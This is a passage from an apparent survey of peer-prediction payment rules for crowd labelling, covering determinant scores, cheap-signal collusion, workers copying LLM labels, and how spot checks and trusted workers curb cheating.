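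When there are two possible labels, the principal needs four items that both workers have labelled to pay the squared determinant. Frongillo (2026) analyses the simplest version in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*.

1. The principal splits the four items into two pairs.
2. A pair of items scores 0 if either worker gave both items the same label.
3. Otherwise it scores +1 if the workers' labels match on both items and −1 if they are opposite on both.
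4. The payment is proportional to the product of the two scores.

In the running example, each pair of items scores 0.18 on average, so the product averages 0.18² = 0.032. The product is zero for about 92% of batches, so most honest work goes unpaid until the next batch. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) derives the least variable payment with the same average. This payment doesn't depend on how the principal pairs the items.

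| What the two workers report on four items | Payment in points |
|---|---|
| Two items both call A and two both call B | 8/3 |
| Two items with A against B and two with B against A | 8/3 |
| Each of the four possible combinations once | −4/3 |
| Anything else | 0 |

In the running example, this payment is positive for 8.4% of batches and negative for 7.1%. When both versions are scaled to the same average, its variance is more than 40% lower than the simple version's. Honest workers still risk losses, whereas a worker who always writes A scores exactly zero every time. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* makes this objection to the determinant rule, and the objection matters for anyone who isn't risk-neutral.

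Kong's theorem also assumes that a worker applies the same reporting habit to every item separately. Frongillo notes that students and reviewers often see their whole batch at once and may adjust their answers, such as to avoid failing everybody. He proves that honest reporting is still a best response for such a worker, provided that his colleagues treat each item separately. Otherwise, workers who never look at the items can outscore honest ones. Two workers who write A, B, A, B on every batch of four without looking each score 1 every time under the simple version, while honest workers would average 0.25 with perfect signals and 0.032 in the running example. In Kong's 2021 description of the recipe, each worker receives the items in an independent random order, so the A, B, A, B pattern earns nothing on average.

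### How many items a rule needs

Four items are the minimum for a dominantly truthful rule with two labels. Aznag and colleagues show algebraically that no rule with a fixed number of items can be dominantly truthful with three or fewer, unless it pays nothing on average.

The probability of any set of reports on k items is a product of k entries in the table of pair probabilities. The average payment is therefore a polynomial of degree at most k in those entries. With two labels, the reports are unrelated exactly when the table's determinant is zero, so a polynomial that is zero for all unrelated reports must have the determinant as a factor. The average payment can't be negative, but the determinant changes sign when one reporter swaps the labels, so the factor must appear twice. The squared determinant has degree four, so estimating it takes four items.

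With four or five items, the determinant rule is therefore the only one possible, apart from changes in its scale. With six items, other rules are possible, including one that pays slightly more when a worker uses one label more often than the other.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the result to any number of labels. When both workers choose from n labels, 2n items are necessary and sufficient, so a five-point grading scale takes ten. If one worker gives between one and five stars and the other answers yes or no, no fixed number of items is enough to pay the first worker anything on average. Kong proves that any such measure must be zero whenever a worker leaves one of the possible labels unused. Two of the five star ratings can carry as much information about a yes-or-no answer as all five, so every star rating is a garbled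 version of one that leaves three labels unused, and garbling can't raise the measure above zero.

The determinant rule can also miss a relationship between workers' reports when there are three or more labels. Suppose the third label is "can't tell" and two workers' reports have these probabilities.

| | Colleague: yes | Colleague: no | Colleague: can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker: yes | 3/18 | 1/18 | 2/18 |
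| Worker: no | 1/18 | 3/18 | 2/18 |
| Worker: can't tell | 2/18 | 2/18 | 2/18 |

The workers share some information about the items, since "yes" is paired with "yes" three times as often as with "no". But the table's determinant is zero because the third row is the average of the other two, so diligent workers would earn nothing on average, whereas a rule that subtracts chance agreement would give them 0.11 points. Kong proves in the 2026 paper that every dominantly truthful rule that uses a fixed number of items has this defect.

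One way round these limits is to accept a weaker guarantee. Dasgupta and Ghosh need only three items because they assume that diligent workers are right more often than wrong and don't reverse their signals. Kong also gives a rule that needs only four items for any number of labels, if workers can misreport only by relabelling, answering blindly or mixing the two.

The other way is to let the number of items vary. Aznag and colleagues propose a rule that uses just under three items on average and, unlike the determinant, rewards every form of dependence.

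1. Both workers label two items.
2. If the worker gave both the same label and so did his colleague, he goes on labelling further items until he repeats that label. His score is the number of further items minus one.
3. Otherwise the work stops. He scores −1 if the colleague used the same label twice and 0 if she didn't.

In the running example the worker labels 2.56 items on average and scores 0.065. But once he reaches the further items, he can write any other label for as long as he likes, and each one raises his score. Aznag and colleagues point out this weakness themselves and describe a slower rule whose score doesn't depend on the number of items.

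| Rule | What the principal must know | Items needed | Guarantee for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement minus chance agreement | That diligent workers are usually right, with two labels | 3 | Best-paid equilibrium |
| Correlated agreement | Which labels go together | 3, or many if she has to learn this | Best-paid equilibrium, with possible ties |
| Peer truth serum | Roughly how rare and how easily confused the labels are | A few to 100 or so | Best-paid equilibrium |
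| Mutual information | Nothing | No fixed number | Honest reporting is best whatever the colleague reports |
| Determinant | That both workers use the same number of labels | 2 per label | The same, if workers treat each item separately |

A principal who uses only two labels and has screened her workers for competence has little reason to go beyond the first rule. The determinant rule lets her drop an assumption that usually holds, but under it workers earn nothing for most batches.

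### From honest reports to effort

In her 2021 paper, Kong extends the theory to effort by treating low effort as another source of noise. A worker who makes less than full effort receives a garbled version of the signal that full effort would have given him, and he may garble it again when he reports it.

Under a dominantly truthful rule, a worker has no reason to add the second kind of noise, so his pay depends only on the first. He then only has to decide how much of that noise to remove before further improvement takes more effort than the extra pay is worth to him. In the running example, the determinant would be 0.25 if both workers always saw the truth. Each worker's accuracy of 0.8 multiplies it by 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which gives 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. If either worker guessed, his factor would be 0, and so would the determinant.

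Squaring the determinant makes partial effort less attractive. Someone who examines half of his items and guesses the rest halves his score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule but cuts the squared determinant to a quarter. Squaring also makes his score more sensitive to his colleague's effort. If she examines only half of her items, the principal has to double the payment per point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to give him the same incentive, and quadruple it under the squared determinant.

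The squared determinant can also reward the wrong kind of effort. In Kong's example, Alice and Bob check whether products are good or bad, and Alice can use an easy method or a careful one. The easy method costs her 1 and identifies every bad product, but it also labels 40% of the good ones bad. The careful method costs her 10 and is right 80% of the time for both good and bad products. Both methods multiply the determinant by 0.6, so she earns the same with either and chooses the easy one. The principal values the resulting labels at 15 if Alice uses the easy method and 50 if she uses the careful one. Bob's effort costs 1, so after covering both agents' effort costs, the principal can gain at most 13 with the easy method and 39 with the careful one.

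Kong shows that the best rule in her model is a threshold. The principal works out what the table of reports would look like if both workers made the effort she wants. If the actual reports are at least as informative, she pays each worker slightly more than the cost of that effort, and otherwise she pays nothing. Alice's low-effort method fails the test because no garbling of its results could produce those of the careful method. The principal keeps almost the full 39.

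The principal would need infinitely many items to apply the threshold exactly, because she has to know the table of reports precisely. Kong constructs rules for finite batches that come as close to the threshold rule as desired if the batches are large enough. These rules remain dominantly truthful, but the effort she wants is only an approximate equilibrium, in which a worker might still gain a little by changing his effort. The principal also has to know the workers' costs and how common each true label is. Kong assumes that when there are several equilibria, the workers choose the one that is best for whichever of them does worse. Without that assumption, they might both stay idle, since a worker who makes the full effort alone earns nothing under a threshold rule.

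## When workers can agree on something easier

The rules that subtract chance agreement assume that workers can agree about a particular item only by examining it, but most items have features that workers can agree on without doing so. Two students who grade the same essay both see how long it is, and two moderators both see an image's file name. A *cheap signal* is a feature like these that all workers can observe without the effort the principal wants. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give as examples an essay's grammatical mistakes and a restaurant's decor, which a reviewer can judge without eating there.

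Suppose the images in the running example have numbers for file names, half of them even, and the numbers are unrelated to the true labels. Two workers who write A for even numbers and B for odd ones agree on every shared item and half the time on separate items. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they average 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per item, while two diligent workers average 0.18. At 5.56 per point, diligent workers only just cover the cost of their effort, and file-name readers keep 2.78 per item. Raising the pay to 20 per point widens the gap, with diligent workers keeping 2.60 and file-name readers keeping 10.

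The file-name plan is an equilibrium. If one of the two workers starts examining the images, his signals are unrelated to his colleague's reports, so he does more work and scores zero on average. Other rules that correct for chance are just as vulnerable to this kind of plan.

| Rule | Two diligent workers | Two file-name readers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement minus chance agreement | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Peer truth serum, very many items | 0.36 | 1.00 |
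| Squared determinant | 0.0081 | 0.0625 |
| Mutual information | 0.096 bits | 1 bit |

Workers who read only the file names earn 2.8 times as much as diligent workers under the first two rules, 7.7 times as much under the squared determinant and about ten times as much under mutual information. This is consistent with Dasgupta and Ghosh's theorem, which assumes that items look alike until workers examine them.

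### Two impossibility theorems

Gao and colleagues prove that every rule in a very broad class has this weakness. In their model, a worker can get two signals about an item, one that takes effort and one that doesn't, and the principal wants to know the first. The theorems depend on three premises.

- The principal bases payments on the workers' reports alone.
- Her mechanism is *universal*, meaning that she can run it without knowing how the workers' signals relate to one another, and with any number of workers from three upwards.
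- The mechanism can elicit at least two signals. It can elicit a signal if everyone reporting that signal honestly is an equilibrium.

The first theorem is that for every universal mechanism, there is a setting where honestly reporting the wanted signal is not Pareto dominant. The proof swaps the roles of the two signals. Suppose a teacher wants an essay graded on its argument, and graders can also see its spelling at a glance.

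1. If graders earn more when they all report on spelling than when they all report on the argument, honest grading isn't the best-paid equilibrium, and the proof is finished.
2. If they earn more by reporting on the argument, imagine a second course in which the statistics are the other way round. There, graders' impressions of spelling relate to one another as impressions of the argument did in the first course, and vice versa. The teacher sees only grades and doesn't know which statistics belong to which feature, so she pays the same amounts for the same patterns of grades. In the second course, graders therefore earn more by reporting on spelling.
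3. If some graders earn more in one equilibrium and some in the other, neither equilibrium Pareto dominates the other.

The second theorem adds the assumption that the wanted signal takes effort and the other takes none. For every universal mechanism, there is then a setting in which all workers are strictly better off reporting the effortless signal. The proof uses a setting where both signals have the same statistics. Suppose that half of the pictures in the running example show daylight, and that workers can tell this at a glance with an accuracy of 0.8. Reports about daylight are then statistically identical to reports about the true label, so workers get the same pay and save the effort, which is worth 1 per item.

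### How much the premises matter

The second premise rules out Miller and colleagues' original method, which requires the principal to know the probabilities, and the Bayesian truth serum, which requires an unlimited number of respondents. But knowing the probabilities would not be enough, because even a rule that the principal designed for signals with an accuracy of exactly 0.8 fails in the daylight example.

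Workers who all see the file name perfectly can also imitate honest work if each privately reverses the file-name label on a random 20% of items. They then agree on 68% of items and produce every combination of labels as often as diligent workers do, so any rule based only on reports pays both groups the same on average. The file name works like the coin that lets a single worker defeat every contract, except that any number of workers can share it. To do better, the principal has to know the file names, or drop the first premise and compare some reports with trusted ones. Gao and colleagues find that this comparison works better without peer scoring than with it.

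Workers do have to coordinate on a feature that has nothing to do with the truth. If half of them write A for even-numbered files and half write B, workers who label by file name score zero on average. Gao and colleagues point out that workers can turn any visible description into a balanced label by applying a fixed formula to it, but strangers are unlikely to choose the same formula. The principal can also remove some features, for instance by giving each worker a different file name for the same image, but she can't hide an essay's length from someone who is supposed to read it.

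Reporting file names can pay better than working even when most colleagues work. If a share p of colleagues report file names and the rest work honestly, a worker averages 0.5p points by reporting file names and 0.18(1 − p) by working. Once p exceeds about 26%, reporting file names earns more, whatever the price per point. A flat bonus for agreement fails at the same threshold, so correcting for chance agreement doesn't help here.

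Workers don't need to coordinate at all when the easier signal is a rough guide to the truth. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) describes a set of essays of which half are good and half are well written. Quality and writing match in 80% of the essays. A careful grader judges quality correctly 70% of the time, a less careful one judges writing correctly 90% of the time, and everyone can see the length. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two graders average 0.08 points if both report quality, 0.32 if both report writing, and 0.5 if both report length.

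If one of these graders honestly reports quality, the other averages 0.08 points for also reporting quality and 0.096 for reporting the writing. The writing predicts the first grader's opinion better because the second grader sees it more clearly. Honest grading is therefore not an equilibrium, and a grader has a reason to stop reading carefully even without an agreement.

The theorems show that every mechanism fails in some cases, but not how often. Gao and colleagues write of an "element of luck", since honest work pays best only if the wanted signal happens to produce high enough scores. In the running example, an easier signal can outscore honest work only if workers can read it accurately and it is neither too rare nor too common. If half the items have a feature and workers read it correctly with probability r, they average (2r − 1)²/2 points, which is less than the honest 0.18 when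 r is below 0.8. If workers read the feature perfectly but a share f of items have it, they average 2f(1 − f), which is less than 0.18 when f is under 10% or over 90%. In those cases, honest work is the better-paid equilibrium if the price per point is high enough. Essay grading looks like a case where the mechanism fails, because length and spelling vary a lot and are much easier to judge than an argument.

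### Guessing what the principal thinks

Workers can also learn something about the person who judges them. In the economist Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), a worker and his manager each form a noisy opinion about the same matter, and the worker also picks up hints about the manager's opinion. The firm has no objective measure, so it judges the worker's report by comparing it with the manager's view. The worker therefore shifts his report from what he found towards what he expects the manager to think. Stronger incentives to work also encourage him to conform, so the firm may do better to weaken them.

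Suppose the principal in the running example labels each item herself with an accuracy of 0.8 and pays a bonus when the worker agrees with her. A diligent worker matches her label 68% of the time. If he also has a hint, he can repeat it without examining the item and match her label with probability h. The smallest bonus that makes examining the item worthwhile is 1/(0.68 − h), which is 5.56 when the hint is worthless (h = 0.5) and 12.50 when h is 0.6. Once h exceeds 0.68, he repeats the hint even if he has already examined the item and found the opposite.

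Experts face the same temptation when they expect less informed people to judge them. Kong and Schoenebeck ask which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so an expert who earns a bonus for agreeing with them does better by answering "Florida".

### Paying for what the cheap signal misses

A principal who knows the easy signal can stop paying for it. In the running example, she sorts the images into two piles by whether their file names are even or odd. When she deducts agreement on separate items, she takes both items from the same pile. File-name readers then agree on all of the separate items as well as the shared ones, so they average zero. Diligent workers still average 0.18, because the true labels are split as evenly within each pile as they were before sorting.

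Sorting also removes some honest agreement if the cheap signal is correlated with the truth. In the table below, all workers and the principal see a cheap signal whose errors are independent of the workers' errors. The worker's colleague is diligent, so honest work earns 0.18 without sorting.

| Accuracy of the cheap signal | Score for reporting it, unsorted | Score for honest work, sorted | Smallest sufficient price per point, sorted |
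|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.180 | 5.56 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.151 | 6.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.115 | 8.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.065 | 15.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.034 | 29.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.007 | 140.29 |

Without sorting, an easy signal with an accuracy of 0.7 raises the necessary price to 1/(0.18 − 0.12) = 16.67, and no price is enough once the accuracy reaches 0.8. With sorting, anyone who reports the easy signal scores zero, and a finite price always works. But that price rises steeply as the easy signal becomes more accurate, because the worker's effort adds less to what the principal already knows.

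Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme applies this idea to several low-effort signals at once. It assumes that someone who makes more effort also knows what a less careful person would conclude. For example, a grader who has read an essay for its argument has also seen its grammar and length.

1. Each grader reports the most demanding evaluation she has made and, if she likes, the easier ones too.
2. For each kind of evaluation, the principal measures how much the grader's reports reveal about a colleague's, beyond what the colleague's easier evaluations already reveal.
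3. She multiplies each amount by a price for that kind of evaluation, and adds up the results.

Their essay example shows why step 2 matters. A grader who judges only length and writing shares 0.919 natural-logarithm units of mutual information with a colleague who makes all three evaluations. Judging quality as well raises this only to 0.931. Once the principal sets aside what the colleague's views on length and writing reveal, careful reading yields 0.0115 and judging the writing only 0.0041. She can then pay about 424 per unit for quality, 0.56 for writing, and almost nothing for length.

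In the example, two quick graders need an effort of 5 to judge the quality, and eight slow ones need 10. At these prices, the quick graders read carefully for about 5 each, and the slow ones are better off doing nothing. The principal pays about 10 in total, which just covers the cost of the work. But the high price makes the scheme sensitive to measurement errors. If she overestimates the information about quality by 0.01, she overpays by more than 4, almost one grader's fee.

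In the idealised version of this scheme, a grader does best to report honestly whatever the others do, but she gains from making an effort only if she expects somebody else to judge the quality too. One practical version needs only a few essays but requires everyone to know which evaluations are harder than others. Another infers this from the reports, but Kong and Schoenebeck analyse it only for an unlimited number of essays. They also concede that lazy graders could agree on something that a careful reader would never notice, such as the third letter of the third word. They suggest a simple version in which some graders spend only 15 seconds on each essay and the others are paid for the information they add. Machine learning could also supply the quick evaluations.

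### Labels copied from a language model

With a language model, workers can get a signal for almost any item with little effort, and the signal is often accurate. Estimates of how many workers use one vary widely. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured use directly on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online research. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them by time with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over the period. About 68% of the workers had used it on a submission at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

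The true rate on Prolific could be higher or lower. The workers volunteered their histories, three-quarters of them also used other AI services that the study didn't cover, and frequent ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than others do.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They recorded copying and pasting and asked participants whether they had used AI. These signs pointed to AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. No participants on Prolific had closely related internet addresses, but 41% of those on Mechanical Turk did, which suggests that some of them were working together.

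These figures come mostly from written answers, and labelling may differ. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of the suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although the leading chatbots answer it easily. Some of the suspected users may have pasted in AI text for the written questions and clicked at random on the rest. But 53% of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study involved a choice, a rating or another fixed-form answer, and Prolific's AI detector doesn't check those.

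Copied answers tend to resemble one another, and a peer-prediction rule would reward that similarity. Xu and Malkin measured how similar answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum, and found an average of 0.54 among suspected AI users and 0.35 among the others. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and 14 of the 44 named high similarity between workers as a sign.

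Few buyers punish copying. Workers in Sehgal and colleagues' study were paid for 99.6% of their AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the researchers confirmed that the instructions banned AI. But contractors who rate OpenAI's chatbot answers risk dismissal. Under internal guidelines that Cox obtained, their reviewers must not explain what made them suspicious, because that could help the contractors hide their use of AI.

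Copying can earn more than honest work even if it is as rare as it is on Prolific. The unsorted column of the table above shows what a single copier earns when his colleague works honestly. If the model is right 90% of the time, he scores 0.24 without effort, while honest work scores 0.18. His colleague doesn't have to copy too, because the model predicts the colleague's report better than the copier's own judgement would.

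Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt the sorting method to this problem. The principal has a language model label some or all of the items and groups them by the model's label. She applies Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement within each group, then averages the results, giving larger groups more weight.

Her copy has to be close to the workers' copies. In the file-name example, if she records 10% of the file names wrongly, the file-name readers agree on all shared items and on 82% of the separate ones. They then average 0.18 points, the same as diligent workers.

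Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers every kind of cheating, but it requires the principal's labels to account for almost everything the copied labels reveal about the truth and about each other. If some correlation remains between the copies, workers may gain by mixing them with their own judgement, for example by writing "no" only when that is both their own answer and the model's. The weaker guarantee covers workers who, for each item, either report honestly or ignore their own judgement and submit a copied or random label. It requires only that, within the groups, the labels of two diligent workers are more strongly related than either two copied labels or a copied label and a diligent worker's label.

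They checked these conditions on two sets of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people recruited on Prolific had compared pairs of chatbot answers to 10,461 prompts. Five language models, including GPT-4, labelled the same items several times.

The condition for the stronger guarantee failed because labels from separate runs of one model remained related even after grouping. The condition for the weaker guarantee generally held if the principal and the copiers used the same model. For example, GPT-4's labels for the chatbot answers were more closely related to a person's labels than two experts' labels were to each other. Once the items were grouped by a second set of GPT-4 labels, the two experts' labels were more closely related. Grouping was much less effective when the principal and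 the copiers used different models.

To test whether the scores could identify cheaters, Zhang and colleagues replaced some human workers with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common label. Each figure below is the probability that a randomly chosen human worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

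| Task | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Grouping made little difference for the comments but a large one for the chatbot comparisons. It also protected the principal against unlucky mixtures of cheaters. In the simulations with chatbot answers, correlated agreement alone fell to 0.43 or lower, which is worse than chance, in the worst tenth of runs, while the grouped version stayed near or above 0.77 in nine-tenths of runs. Labelling half the items with a model was usually enough to beat the ungrouped version. If the principal doesn't know which model the workers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest that she score them against each likely model and keep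 the lowest score.

The experiment measured detection, and nobody's pay depended on the scores, so it is not evidence that people would work harder under this rule. The simulated copiers also used only the model's answers, without disguising them. Zhang and colleagues find that older statistical methods for spotting unreliable workers do well without grouping when few workers copy or when the copiers all use different models.

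The method is meant for tasks where human judgement is the standard, and the five models tested are now several generations old. If a model is right far more often than the workers, the agreement that remains after grouping may come mostly from mistakes people share, such as taking a sarcastic comment literally, and the principal would be paying for those mistakes. This is less of a problem when she wants to know which answer people prefer, because she is trying to measure that preference.

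## Spot checks and trusted workers

Labelling by file name pays as well as honest work when the principal can compare a report only with other workers' reports. If she also has a label from outside the group, labels based on file names match it no more often than guesses do. A *trusted report* is an outside label from someone whose honesty and effort are not in doubt, such as a teaching assistant who marks a few of the essays that students grade. It can still be wrong. Trusted reports take time or money, so the principal wants to know how few she needs.

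### The smallest checking rate

In the simplest rule that Gao and colleagues study, the principal obtains a trusted report on each item with a probability p that she announces in advance. On those items she pays the worker according to how well his report agrees with the trusted one, and on the rest she pays him a constant. Other workers' reports don't affect his pay, so he has as much reason to work when he expects them to idle as when he expects them to be diligent. Two of the paper's three authors had earlier helped run a peer-grading system of this kind in a large class, and found that it worked well over three years.

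The constant doesn't affect the worker's choice, because he gets it whether or not he works. Let H be his average reward on a checked item if he works and reports honestly, and L the highest average he can get without working. Working costs 1, so it is worthwhile if pH − 1 is at least pL, where p is the checking rate. The lowest sufficient rate is therefore 1/(H − L).

Suppose the trusted source in the running example has an accuracy of 0.8, like a diligent worker, and the principal pays a bonus for matching it. A diligent worker matches it 68% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time, so H − L is 0.18 times the bonus. If she can offer at most 20, she has to check 1/3.6, or 28%, of the items. With no limit on the bonus, she could check as rarely as she liked, but checking only 1% of them would require a bonus of 556. Goel and Faltings (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, compare this with ticket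 inspections on public transport, where rare checks deter fare-dodgers only if the penalty is very high.

The rate also depends on how good the trusted source is and on what the worker can find out without effort. The table shows the smallest sufficient rate at a bonus of 20.

| Accuracy of the trusted source | No cheap signal | Cheap signal right 60% of the time | Cheap signal right 70% of the time |
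|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 31% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 63% | impossible |

Gao and colleagues rule out the "impossible" cases by assuming that a worker who is certain of being checked would rather work than report the low-effort signal. They remark that if this signal were perfect, the principal wouldn't want anyone to work. But if it is right 75% of the time, the principal may well want the more accurate label and still be unable to get it with a bonus of 20.

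The errors of the trusted source matter less if the principal knows how common they are. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, extend proper scoring rules to a principal who has only a noisy stand-in for the truth, but knows its biases. In the running example, she can pay 4.44 for a match with the trusted report and charge 1.11 for a mismatch. A correct label then earns 0.8 × 4.44 − 0.2 × 1.11 = 3.33 on average, and a wrong one earns zero, just as if she had paid 3.33 for each correct label. If she can't fine workers, she has to add 1.11 to both payments. She then pays 5.56 for a match, as before, and the added 1.11 is the cost of the noise.

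### Why peer scoring can raise the rate

Paying a constant on unchecked items seems wasteful, since the principal could score those reports against colleagues' reports instead. Suppose she does this with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts chance agreement. She scores checked items the same way, but against the trusted report, and pays 20 per point on every item. An honest worker averages 0.18 points on any item if his colleagues are honest too, so he keeps 3.6 − 1 = 2.60 per item.

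Workers can also agree to label by file name. They then average zero on checked items but 0.5 points, worth 10, on unchecked ones. A worker who examines the images instead gains 3.6 on each checked item and nothing on unchecked items, where his reports no longer match anyone's.

| Share of items checked | Everyone works | Everyone reports file names | One worker works, the rest report file names |
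|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2.60 | 7.20 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.80 |
| 74% | 2.60 | 2.60 | 1.66 |
| 81% | 2.60 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

With peer scoring, the principal must check 74% of the items before honest work becomes the best-paid equilibrium, and 81% before the file-name equilibrium disappears. If she instead pays a constant on unchecked items, checking 28% is enough to make honest work each worker's best choice, whatever the others do. Peer scoring requires more checks because it pays workers for agreeing with the group, and the checks have to outweigh that pay.

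Gao and colleagues prove a general version. Their theorem covers any peer-scoring scheme in which, if effort cost nothing and the principal checked nothing, everyone reporting the low-effort signal would be an equilibrium that paid every worker at least as much as honesty. For any cost of effort, a principal who uses such a scheme on unchecked items needs at least as many checks to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium as one who pays a constant for those items needs to make honesty each worker's best choice.

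The proof considers the two ways in which honesty can become the best-paid equilibrium.

1. The checks can remove the cheap equilibrium. For this, they have to persuade a worker to give up his peer score as well as to make the effort. Under the constant rule they only have to pay for the effort.
2. The checks can leave the cheap equilibrium in place but make honesty pay more. For this, they have to make up the difference between the peer scores of the two groups, again on top of the effort.

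The condition holds for every universal peer-prediction method that Gao and colleagues knew of, if all workers read the low-effort signal perfectly and it is spread evenly over the labels. It can fail when there is no shared feature. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, workers who always write A earn nothing, so at 20 per point honesty is the best-paid equilibrium even without checks. Removing the idle equilibria still requires checking 28% of items, because a worker who makes an effort while the others idle earns points only on checked items. If workers instead get a flat bonus of 20 for agreement, the thresholds are 74% and 81% even without a shared feature, since everyone can write A.

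### When money matters as well as checks

The theorem concerns only the number of checks. Gao and colleagues assume that the principal doesn't mind how much she gives out in rewards, which suits a teacher who awards marks or a website that awards badges. They leave minimising checks and pay together for later work.

If the principal pays in money, the constant should be zero. She then pays a bonus of 5.56/p on the share p of items she checks, and a diligent worker averages 3.78 whatever share she checks. He would average the same under the contract that pays two workers for agreeing, but checking requires only one worker per item. With the bonus capped at 20, checking is cheaper than hiring the second worker if a trusted report costs her less than 13.60. Paying a flat bonus of 20 for agreement on the unchecked items as well would raise each worker's average pay from 3.78 to 13.60.

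Peer scores have one advantage that the theorem leaves out. When a single wage covers many items, a score based on all of them follows a worker's effort more closely than a score based on the few that the principal has checked, so smaller prizes can motivate the same effort. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this advantage as the share of items a principal would have to compare with the truth to get an equally useful score. In its simulation, 50 workers labelled 50 items each, with five workers on every item, prizes that depended on rank, and error rates from a real task on Mechanical Turk. When workers chose an effort of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, correlated agreement was nearly as good as checking half of the items, and plain agreement and the peer truth serum were better than checking 60%. The determinant rule did badly because its scores were very noisy.

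The paper by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown originally had the subtitle "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", a claim that Xu and colleagues say they refute or at least qualify. The journal version, *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* (2019), drops the phrase. Xu and colleagues' simulation, however, assumes that workers report what they see and all settle on the same level of effort. It shows how little a principal has to pay for slightly more care from people who are already working, but it can't show whether they would rather label by file name.

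The principal may also need fewer checks if they choose where to use them. Gao and colleagues suggested letting the checking rate depend on the reports. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) develops rules that set the rate by how many graders gave each of two grades, and measures how often these rules require a teaching assistant to grade. On the moderation site, if anyone who looks at an image learns the truth, a disagreement proves that somebody didn't look, and one trusted report shows who was wrong. The site still has to check some unanimous verdicts, because moderators can also agree without looking.

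### How small a share of trusted workers is enough

The principal can also rely on trusted people working among the others, without checking anything. Dasgupta and Ghosh suppose that a few of the workers always try hard and report honestly, as a teaching assistant might. If everybody else idles, an ordinary worker scores zero on average by idling too, but more than zero by working, because he is sometimes compared with a trusted colleague. They conclude that the only reasonable equilibrium is for everyone to work, "no matter how small this fraction" of trusted people is. The principal doesn't have to know who the trusted people are or pay workers extra for agreeing with them.

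A flat bonus for agreement, by contrast, removes the equilibria in which workers make no effort only if the principal can identify the trusted workers. The bonus for agreeing with them must then grow in inverse proportion to the share of workers who are trusted.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule has the same problem once effort costs something. They prove that the lone worker's score is positive and then multiply all scores by a number large enough to cover the cost of his effort, but they don't say how large. As when a colleague works only some of the time, the price per point in the running example has to exceed 5.56/ε, where ε is the share of colleagues who are trusted.

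| Share of trusted workers | Smallest price per point | Average pay per label if everyone works | The same, if the principal can't levy fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22 | 4 | 26 |
| 10% | 56 | 10 | 66 |
| 5% | 111 | 20 | 131 |
| 1% | 556 | 100 | 656 |

The last column is higher because scores can be −1, so she has to add a point to each score to avoid fines. At a price of 20 per point, the smallest sufficient share is 28%, the same as the smallest rate for spot checks.

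If the principal doesn't know who is trusted, she has to pay the high price on every item. If she knows, she can pay 111 for a match with a trusted worker and nothing elsewhere. At a trusted share of 5%, this costs her 3.78 per label instead of 131. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that the principal can manage too few random checks, but the same objection applies to a tiny fraction of trusted workers. Both methods work if the reward is large enough.

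The theorem also assumes that workers who skip the task have no shared cue to coordinate on. If the others label items by file name, doing the same pays better than working unless the trusted share is above about 74%, whatever the price per point. It also remains an equilibrium for everyone to report the opposite of their signal, though this pays less than honesty. With 5% trusted workers and a price of 111 per point, each worker nets 17 per item when everyone reverses their signals and 19 when everyone is honest.

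### Passing diligence down a chain

A principal with some information of her own can use it to make one worker diligent, then use that worker to make the next one diligent. Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2024) work out the cheapest contract of this kind in *Managing Information Production in Teams*. In the running example, suppose the principal labels an item with an accuracy of 0.8.

1. The first worker earns slightly more than 5.56 if his label matches hers. Nobody else's report affects his pay, so working is his best choice whatever the others do.
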